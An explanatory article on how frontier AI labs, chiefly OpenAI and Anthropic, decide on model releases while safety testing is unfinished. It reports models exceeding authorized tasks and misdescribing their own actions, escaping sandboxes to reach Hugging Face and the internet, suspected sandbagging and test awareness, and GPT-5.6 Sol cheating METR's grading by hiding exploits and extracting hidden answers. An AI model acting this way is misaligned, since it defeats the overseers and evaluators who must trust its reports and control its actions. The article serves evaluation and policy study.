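# How frontier AI labs decide a model is ready for release when safety testing is unfinished

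## What a release decision is and why testing can be unfinished

A release decision is an AI lab's choice whether to give people outside the lab access to a new model. The choice is hardest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because nobody knows everything such a model can do when it launches. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced this choice twice in September 2026. Early in the month it released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published days before the release, the model, given suitable tools and access, could find unreported security holes and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without a human directing each step. By the end of the month OpenAI had cancelled the October launch of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports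 that in internal tests the newer model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately.

### From training to launch

A lab trains a frontier model in stages and saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. The later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Further training can change what the model can do and how it behaves, so a test result from one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

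Staff usually get a model before customers do. In internal deployment, a lab's own staff use a model for practical work, whether or not the lab later releases it. Release is also called external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different precautions for each stage. During research, the lab keeps the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. For internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse by the public. Models can also be dangerous before release. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had no monitoring running on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is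 rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

One of the two broad types of test a lab runs before launch is the capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do, including harmful tasks, when testers try hard to make it succeed. Testers use prompting, tools and extra training to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, they mostly want to know the uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources they have. Labs compare the results with a safety framework, their published rules linking test results to safeguards and release decisions. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the lab must have stronger safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and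 Critical.

An alignment evaluation examines what a model tends to do, such as deceiving users or exceeding its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists many of these evaluations, including tests of whether Astra respected warnings, whether it used a forbidden shortcut planted in a hard hacking exercise, and whether it deceived users when its search tool was broken. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

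External evaluators are organisations outside the lab that test the model or review the lab's evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, a private one, contributed alignment tests to the Astra card. OpenAI has since signed agreements with Apollo and three other evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these agreements can give the evaluators checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with the researchers responsible.

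Safeguards come next. These measures reduce harm from a capable model and include refusal training, filters, monitoring and restricted access. For Astra, OpenAI blocked advanced work such as writing exploits but allowed defensive tasks such as secure code review. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI planned to let trusted users in a programme named Daybreak do more later. This is a form of staged release, in which a lab first gives access to a small or vetted group and widens it as evidence accumulates.

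The lab then reviews the test results and safeguards together. OpenAI describes a group of senior staff that reads one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, then assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. The group makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides whether to release the model. If a lab approves a release, it launches the model and publishes a system card (some labs say model card), which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

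Monitoring continues after launch and can catch things that the tests missed, but by then the model is already in use. OpenAI extended its checks for misaligned behaviour to every outside use of Astra that involves tools, which it said takes significant computing power. Constantin puts the overhead of monitoring OpenAI's own use of Astra at roughly 20 per cent, and the aim there is to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

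### Four ways testing can be unfinished

A lab's safety evidence can have four different kinds of gaps at launch, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The simplest reason testing is unfinished is a shortage of time. Good tests exist and the testers know how to run them, but the launch date arrives before they finish. For example, an outside team might ask for six weeks with a model, get one, and report only on the tests it managed to run. The lab can address this by delaying the launch or by limiting it to the uses the testers covered. Anyone judging such a launch from the published record needs to know how long each tester had the model, which a list of tests doesn't show.

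Testers can also finish testing a version of the model that is never released. OpenAI describes an example in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Before it launched GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside red teamers, people who attack a model to find its faults, spent several months testing snapshots from different stages of training and safety work. Early access lets testers find problems while there is still time to fix them, but the released version may no longer have the faults they found and may have new ones.

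Sometimes the mismatch is deliberate. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) in 29.2 per cent of the simulated runs. Removing the safeguards is a sensible way to learn what the underlying model tends to do, but it does not measure how often the released product would do the same. To learn that, the lab also has to test the final configuration or show that nothing relevant changed between the tested and released versions.

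Testers can also finish testing the right model without settling whether it has crossed a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra's preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused any work with Astra that did not meet tighter security rules and continued testing, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts. A precautionary designation means treating a model as past a threshold because tests could not rule that out. OpenAI took the precautions but did not apply the formal label until 1 September, before Astra's launch, when further evidence persuaded it that the model did meet the threshold.

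Some doubt remained when GPT-6.2 Astra launched in November. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress over GPT-6 Astra, but one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, and another, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses. After reviewing the system card, the newsletter writer thezvi offered a best guess in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model recognised the tests and underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can also disagree simply because they set different tasks. In either case, repeating the same tests would not help much. The lab needs harder or better-designed tests, and until it has them, it can act as though the more worrying results were correct.

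Finally, an adequate test may not exist. OpenAI concedes this for some risks in its Preparedness Framework, which lists them as "Research Categories". One is a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown, and OpenAI considers the threat model for it too immature for full tracking. OpenAI adds a capability to its main list, which has High and Critical thresholds, only if it can construct evaluations that closely track the potential harm. This is reasonable, since a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, but it means that a risk nobody can measure has no threshold of its own, however severe the harm might be. Delaying the launch doesn't help with such a risk unless somebody uses the time to develop a test. Without one, the lab can still restrict access, monitor heavily, or keep the model in-house.

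The testing of GPT-6.1 Astra had none of these gaps on the points that stopped its release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Delaying release for more testing would not have fixed this, because the model itself needed work.

### Why no lab can test everything

Testing can be unfinished partly because a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. The GPT-4o red teamers spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, a wide range for a test team but still much narrower than the public. Even very large tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a lab runs *n* independent test tasks and never sees a particular bad behaviour. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate *p* compatible with that result solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives about 3/*n*. For a clean run of 54,000 tasks, the size of OpenAI's Codex simulation,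 the bound is about 1 in 18,000. If customers then ran a million tasks a day, the behaviour could occur about 55 times a day without contradicting the test. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the test tasks resemble what customers will do, whereas the Codex tasks came from OpenAI's own staff.

People also keep getting better at drawing out a model's capabilities after launch. A capability evaluation depends on the testers' skill and tools as well as on the model, so a failed attempt shows only that those testers did not succeed with those tools. After release, many more people try, and they build new tools for the model. OpenAI defines its Critical level for cybersecurity partly in terms of what a "tool-augmented" model can do, so in principle a model could cross the threshold months after release without itself changing. OpenAI also recognises that advances in reasoning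 can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which lets it release models more often and means it must find evaluations that keep up.

Agents make testing harder. An agent is a model that carries out a long series of steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Each step changes the situation for the next, so there are far more possible paths than testers can check, and some take the agent outside its environment. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was in training and supposedly offline exploited a weakness in the network's address system and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

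Testers can put an agent in a simulated world to avoid real damage, but the agent may detect the simulation and behave differently. A longer test of the same design does not fix this. AISI acknowledged that detecting the simulation could have influenced some of Astra's behaviour in the supply-chain tests. OpenAI likewise treats evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a limit on what its alignment results show. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra did.

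Testing has no natural end, so a lab has to argue from the evidence it has that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A formal, structured version of this argument is called a safety case, and aviation and nuclear power rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that it will struggle to make them as rigorous as those industries do, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity.

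### The main labs and their frameworks

Each of the main labs has its own safety framework:

- OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models): the Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025.
- Anthropic (Claude): the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose third version took effect in February 2026.
- Google DeepMind (Gemini): the Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version appeared in September 2025.
- Meta (Llama, and since 2026 Muse): the Frontier AI Framework, first published in February 2025.
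- xAI (Grok): the Risk Management Framework, August 2025.

OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin notes that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI builds. In November OpenAI was still rating GPT-6.2 against the framework's High and Critical thresholds. It also published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how its practices line up with legal requirements in California and the European Union. That document uses the law's definitions, so the two frameworks can define catastrophic risk differently.

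## Which releases must be tested and reported before launch

A safety framework affects only the launches it covers, and each lab decides which those are. A lab may have a duty to test a model before release and a separate duty to publish the results. The two don't always go together, since a lab can test a minor update thoroughly without publishing the results. The law now requires some reporting too, but OpenAI (2026) still treats its own Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

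### OpenAI's "plausible chance" rule

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks at that threshold. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that lists the ways a severe harm could happen and the safeguards meant to prevent each one.

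Suppose OpenAI already has such a report for a model at the High level in biology and builds a successor that it expects to stay at High. Read literally, the general rule does not cover the successor for biology. If the successor might reach Critical, the old report is not enough and the framework applies.

OpenAI's examples are broader than the rule. They include every frontier model the company plans to release, whether or not an older report would cover the risks. They also include agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff use them, and significant changes to how people can use an existing model. Incremental updates and distilled models, which are usually smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, count only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Every covered model goes through automated evaluations. The results go to the Safety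 Advisory Group, the senior staff who review the evidence before a launch and decide whether ambiguous cases are covered.

A footnote adds a general exemption. If OpenAI has found that a model is below High, versions that it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from that model ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This saves a lot of work, because labs ship many small variants and few are more dangerous than the original. A compressed copy of GPT-6 Astra would not qualify, because OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity.

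The word "unexpectedly" is the weak point, because the lab has to judge whether capability has jumped before it runs the tests that would show a jump. It therefore relies on forecasts and general benchmarks, which can mislead, as the conflicting biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra showed. OpenAI tested that model and published a card, but a lab that used only the more reassuring result to decide whether the release had to be tested and reported could have skipped the deeper tests that would have corrected that result.

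OpenAI's framework promises disclosure for "major deployments", which is not how it words its duty to test. The disclosure includes the scope of testing, the capability evaluations and the reasoning behind the decision to launch. For a model beyond the High threshold, OpenAI also describes its safeguards, though it may redact or summarise. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI published the same day as the framework, promised findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI gives no numerical definition of either phrase, so it can decide that a particular deployment is not major or that a particular model is not frontier.

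### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes system cards with its models, but since February 2026 it has put its overall assessment of risk in a separate Risk Report, which it publishes on a regular schedule rather than with each model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Risk Reports overlap with system cards on threat models, test results and safeguards, but also assess overall risk and explain why the company is continuing with development and deployment.

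Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models that are public when it is published, as well as internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. These internal models include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

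Under Anthropic's policy, a launch does not have to wait for a Risk Report, and the reports will not accompany each new model. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis, in the system card or elsewhere. The policy does not specify how many days Anthropic has to do this. A launch does need internal approval from the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, whose duties include approving relevant deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments.

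Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the schedule but lets each Risk Report leave out models launched after a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic publishes a report on 1 September with a coverage date of 2 August, the report need not cover a model launched on 3 August. The next report may not appear until 1 March, so the model could be public for almost seven months before a Risk Report covers it, unless it is capable enough to need its own analysis.

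The baseline for deciding whether a new model needs such an analysis has also changed. In February it was the set of models in the most recent Risk Report. By July it was every model whose relevant risks Anthropic had already analysed in public, including in a system card. Suppose a Risk Report covers model A, and Anthropic soon launches B, a large improvement on A, followed by C, which is slightly better than B. The February wording calls for a new discussion of both B and C. Under the July wording, the analysis of B raises the baseline, so C needs none until the next regular report. This avoids repetition, but it also means that a series of small improvements can add up to a large one without triggering a new analysis.

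Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, as it acknowledged in the October 2024 entry of the policy's public change log (Anthropic, 2026). The company said the extra days had improved the elicitation, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Fixed dates give testers a predictable schedule, but the fullest account of risk may arrive long after the launch it concerns.

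### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework commits the company to regularly testing whether its most powerful models are approaching its capability thresholds. It also commits the company to testing models that show an exceptional jump over earlier ones. The February 2025 version applied its final safety review to "general availability", when Google offers a model as a finished product. The September 2025 version extended the review to large-scale internal use of models that reach the thresholds for AI research.

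Under its framework, Meta assesses whether models at or beyond the existing frontier could uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. xAI's framework relies more on benchmark limits, such as a cap on the share of restricted requests that a model answers. Outside reviewers rated both frameworks below those of the other three labs in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic's safety framework received a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. These grades combine several indicators, so they don't separately measure the rules on which releases are covered.

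The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a persistent gap between the frameworks that companies publish and what they do.

### Borderline releases

Most disputes about coverage concern releases other than obviously new flagship models. Version numbers are a poor guide to which releases need testing. OpenAI requires the full process for a model that might cross a new capability threshold, which could include a ".1" update and exclude a model with a whole new number. Version numbers are also partly a marketing choice. Someone judging a launch should ask how the new model was trained and how much its scores changed, and should be suspicious if the lab calls it a breakthrough in its advertising but a minor update in its safety documents.

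"Preview" and "experimental" are even less informative, because they don't indicate how many people have access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, for defensive cybersecurity work only (The Decoder, *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*). That summer, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a preview to trusted partners. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that the US government had requested the limit so that capability assessments could take place, and that the public launch followed on 9 July. In 2025, by contrast, Google opened its "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro to all users of the Gemini app within days.

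All three were releases, since people outside the lab could use the model. OpenAI's framework makes no exception for models labeled as previews. Anthropic's policy distinguishes public from internal deployment, and a model that only eleven partners can use fits neither term neatly. Because a preview open to everyone carries the same risks as an ordinary launch, it makes sense to judge a release by how many people can use the model and what they can do with it, rather than by its label.

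An old model may need to be tested and reported on again if the lab changes what people can do with it. OpenAI's examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and adding significant new features. Whether new work is needed depends on whether the existing reports are still "reasonably applicable". A customer can use fine-tuning to teach the model a specialised skill or to train away its refusals, and a report that assumed those refusals would hold is then out of date. So OpenAI expects its testers to fine-tune a model themselves if it plans to release the weights.

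A new tool, such as web search or the ability to order materials, can have a similar effect. Whether Anthropic writes a supplementary analysis depends on the capability of a newly deployed model or the risks of an internal one, so adding a tool doesn't clearly trigger an analysis. The company commits to tracking noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in its Risk Reports, but it will generally report them in the next edition, after the change has taken effect.

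Both companies' requirements cover some models that only staff can use. OpenAI includes significant internal agents, and it can also select a checkpoint for assessment during development if its forecasts suggest severe risk before release. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses misalignment or automated-research risks significantly beyond those it has already analysed. The 30 days run from the determination, not the first day of use, so a slow determination postpones the deadline.

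Internal models belong in scope because a rule that applied only to external releases would not have covered two incidents in July 2026. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes both incidents, which OpenAI reported within a week. One was the break-in at Hugging Face, which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared to a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight and hitting people who weren't even passengers. In the other, OpenAI had told an unreleased model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

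The following month, OpenAI said it was building in alignment and security safeguards earlier and applying tougher ones when it scales up the later stages of training, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November, OpenAI was describing a process that included a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

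### When the model changes after testing

Even when a framework clearly covers a model, the lab has to decide which checkpoint to test. Testing takes weeks, so a lab that waits for the final version has little time to test it before launch. If the lab starts while the model is still training, it has to decide which tests to repeat on later versions.

The general standard in OpenAI's framework is whether existing reports still reasonably apply to the changed model, with no numerical limit on how much the model can change. What a lab needs to retest depends on what has changed. OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, so those results should still largely hold after a late change to refusal training. But that change makes any earlier test of the safeguards less reliable. Another round of reinforcement learning on coding can raise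 cyber capability and change how the model behaves as an agent, so the lab needs to repeat both the capability and alignment evaluations. If the lab changes only a filter outside the model, it can keep the capability results and test the filter.

A lab can rerun automated evaluations on a new checkpoint fairly quickly, but expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and outside evaluations take much longer. Evidence reused from an earlier checkpoint is therefore likely to come disproportionately from these slower tests, which rely on people. This is awkward because labs use them to check whether the automated tests can be trusted. OpenAI also regards any single round of capability elicitation as a lower bound on what people may get from a model. A result from an earlier checkpoint is weaker still, because the lab has since trained the model further.

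System cards vary in how much they reveal about such changes. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of testing and any context that was "decisive" for the launch, but it does not specifically promise to identify the checkpoint behind each result. Its December 2024 system card for o1 included a general caveat that performance in production might differ slightly because of system updates, final parameters and other factors. Readers cannot tell from this caveat which results might have changed.

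Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, was more specific. It disclosed that Apollo Research had tested an early snapshot, found high rates of deception and advised against releasing that version. Anthropic added that it had since reduced the problem. Readers can therefore tell which version the outside test covered and ask how much of the evidence for the improvement came from Anthropic itself. A card would make the gap between the tested and released versions easy to judge if it named the checkpoint for every major test, described the training that followed and listed the tests that the lab repeated.

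### Late and missing system cards

Four launches in 2025 show how the labs used the flexibility in their rules.

| Model | Launch | System or model card | Days later | The lab's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | The card came with the extension to more subscribers; OpenAI said it had tested before the first launch |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | The launch was "experimental" |
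| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – | Not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 | No official reason at launch |

OpenAI first offered deep research, an agent that browsed the web and wrote long reports, to subscribers on its most expensive plan. The company published the system card more than three weeks later. According to the card, OpenAI had completed its safety tests and internal reviews before the launch. If so, only publication was delayed, but early users had to trust the results without seeing them. OpenAI nevertheless cited deep research as an example when it promised in April to "continue to publish" findings with each frontier release.

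OpenAI made that promise one day after launching GPT-4.1 without a card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. When the model reached ChatGPT a month later, Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, argued that it introduced no new ways of interacting with the model and did not surpass o3, a stronger model that had its own card. OpenAI also included GPT-4.1 in a new public collection of safety scores.

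Heidecke's argument is reasonable for severe risks, since a weaker model is unlikely to cross a threshold that a stronger one has not. It is a less convincing reason to publish nothing at launch. A weaker model can still refuse harmful requests less reliably or behave worse, and a short statement comparing it with the stronger model would have taken OpenAI little effort.

Google told TechCrunch that it had safety-tested and red-teamed Gemini 2.5 Pro and would publish a model card once the model was generally available. It published the card in April, two months before general availability. The delay was consistent with a framework that tied review to general availability, but by then the public had already been using the model for three weeks.

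Grok 4's card had the longest delay. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said soon after launch that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but outsiders could not see the results until the card appeared. Researchers at rival labs criticised xAI for this. Competitors have an interest in such criticism, but it was easy to verify that the card was missing.

In a milder case, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published its report on the risk of sabotage by the model five days later. Anthropic had promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, because it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for AI research and did not want to rely only on subjective judgments. The system card released at launch gave customers most of the evidence.

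These delays prevent customers and outside researchers from checking a lab's reasoning before they use the model, though a delay doesn't prove that the lab skipped a test. Competition gives labs a reason to launch before finishing the documentation.

### SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases

In the broadest count of published safety results, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6 per cent). Only nine (1.1 per cent of all the models) had results at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. Baptista reported these findings for Reuters in October in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*.

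The definition covered results on harmful output, privacy, refusals, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or dangerous capabilities, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Each result had to be for a named model, and a general claim that the company had evaluated the model did not count.

The disclosure rate depends on which models are counted. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the count combined 741 product models with 116 research models, and that SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. If a company released one model in eight sizes and published thorough tests of only the largest, its disclosure rate would be 12.5 per cent, even though OpenAI's rules might exempt the other seven if the largest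 were below High. Companies also name and count their variants differently, and SemiAnalysis warned against turning the rates into a safety ranking. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for US labs, so the count cannot show that Chinese companies publish less than American ones.

No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The many small models in the count don't explain this, because a company would need to publish such tests for only one flagship model to change that.

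A company may have tested a model without publishing the result. DeepSeek, for example, states that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial testing, but a general statement like this didn't count as a published result. Outside organisations also run some tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a July 2025 assessment of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. CAICT rated nine of them medium risk but anonymised most of the results it reported, so outsiders usually cannot match a result to a model.

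## When capability testing counts as complete

Under OpenAI's framework, capability testing ends when the Safety Advisory Group thinks it has enough evidence to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can keep asking for more evidence until then, and the framework sets no minimum number of tests or days.

### OpenAI's procedure

Before testing a model, OpenAI chooses a set of automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, and sets a score for each that would suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold. It calls these scores indicative thresholds. Setting them in advance makes it harder to explain away a worrying result.

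A scalable evaluation measures a proxy for the danger, and for some thresholds that proxy has to be quite distant. One way a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement is to bring about a generational advance, such as the one from o1 to o3 (two of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models), in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Testers can't observe this before launch. OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, whether the model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, but testers need proxies for that as well.

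OpenAI wants its evaluations to have high precision, meaning that most of the models they flag have crossed the capability threshold, and high recall, meaning that they flag most of the models that have crossed it. Lowering the indicative threshold, the score at which a test flags a model, usually improves recall but worsens precision by raising more false alarms. It makes sense to set this score low, because a false alarm creates some extra work for experts, while a miss could lead to the release of a dangerous model without the right safeguards. OpenAI's framework does not list these scores, so readers cannot tell from it how low they are.

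Staff compile the model's scores in a Capabilities Report, together with anything they noticed that should affect how the scores are read. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and can then make one of three findings:

- **The model has crossed the threshold.** The group recommends the matching safeguards and an assessment of whether they work.
- **The model has not crossed it.** If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action.
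- **The group needs more evidence.** It recommends a "deep dive", which can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies, tests by outside evaluators or anything else the group requests.

Deep dives have no time limit. OpenAI also uses deep dives periodically to check that the automated tests still measure what they should. It commits to bringing in outside evaluators for deeper testing only "when available and feasible".

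OpenAI bases the finding on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes both the test scores and how sound the tests were. The group could therefore discount a high score if the answers had leaked into the training data, or distrust a low one if the testers had used poor tools. This flexibility is necessary because test scores are often misleading, but a lab in a hurry could also use it to accept thin evidence.

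OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which tests OpenAI relied on. According to the card, which thezvi quotes, both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the smaller Sol, were Critical for cybersecurity, but only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's staff are supposed to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a finding that it has. This is roughly what happened with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. While OpenAI was still testing the model's cyber capabilities, it isolated the testing environments, restricted network access and strengthened protection of the model's weights. It also planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before launch, as Help Net Security reported.

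### Stopping rules at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Because OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, "crossed" is much easier to establish than "not crossed".

Suppose *s* is the highest capability the testers elicited, *T* is the threshold, and *m* is the most that better elicitation might add. The lab needs *s* ≥ *T* to show that the model has crossed the threshold, and *s* + *m* < *T* to show that it hasn't. OpenAI says it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments, but its framework contains no figure for *m* and no method for estimating it.

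Google DeepMind builds a margin into its tests. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, it runs "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or widen the margin. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an alert for cybersecurity, but Google concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level.

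Anthropic used to put the burden of proof on its evaluators. Under the second version of its policy, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, a full assessment had to map the likely threats and provide strong evidence that the model lacked the skills they required. It also had to show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get useful results from the model. Finally, staff had to forecast how much scores would improve before the next round with further training and better elicitation, which gives an estimate of *m*.

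Under the third version of the policy, each round of assessment ends at the fixed deadline for its Risk Report, whether or not it has produced a result. When a launch falls between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer must judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

None of these rules specifies exactly how much effort a lab must put into testing before it can stop. Anthropic's older rule came closest because it used a realistic attacker's resources as the standard, though staff still had to decide who counted as one.

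### Poor elicitation and saturated tests

Testing can be complete under a lab's own rules and still be weak, often because of poor elicitation, which means failing to draw out the model's full abilities. OpenAI aims to test with the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds, which are programs around a model that let it use tools, take notes and try again. Without any one of these, a test can make a model look less capable than it is. When METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it cautioned that it had worked in a relatively short time with simple scaffolds, and it expected more effort to produce higher scores.

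A test can also become too easy. Researchers call a test saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. An easy test is still useful while models fail it, because a model that can't do a simple version of a dangerous task probably can't do the full one. Once models start passing, a high score shows only that a model is at least as capable as the test requires, and the lab needs harder tasks to find out how far above that level it is. With each new generation of models, some older tests therefore stop providing evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities.

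### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Both problems affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and so did cheating by the model. METR wanted to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

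METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the chance is one half. For a strong model, *h* depends heavily on the longest tasks, because the model completes nearly all of the short ones. If it seems to succeed at most of the long ones too, the curve doesn't fall to one half within the range of the tests, and METR has to extrapolate.

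METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

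| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

None of these methods is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success treats stealing the answer as the same skill as working it out, although someone worried about hacking might consider the cheating a sign of skill too. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

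METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. When it tested OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. That estimate was also uncertain, but it was precise enough for METR to judge the model a low-risk, incremental improvement.

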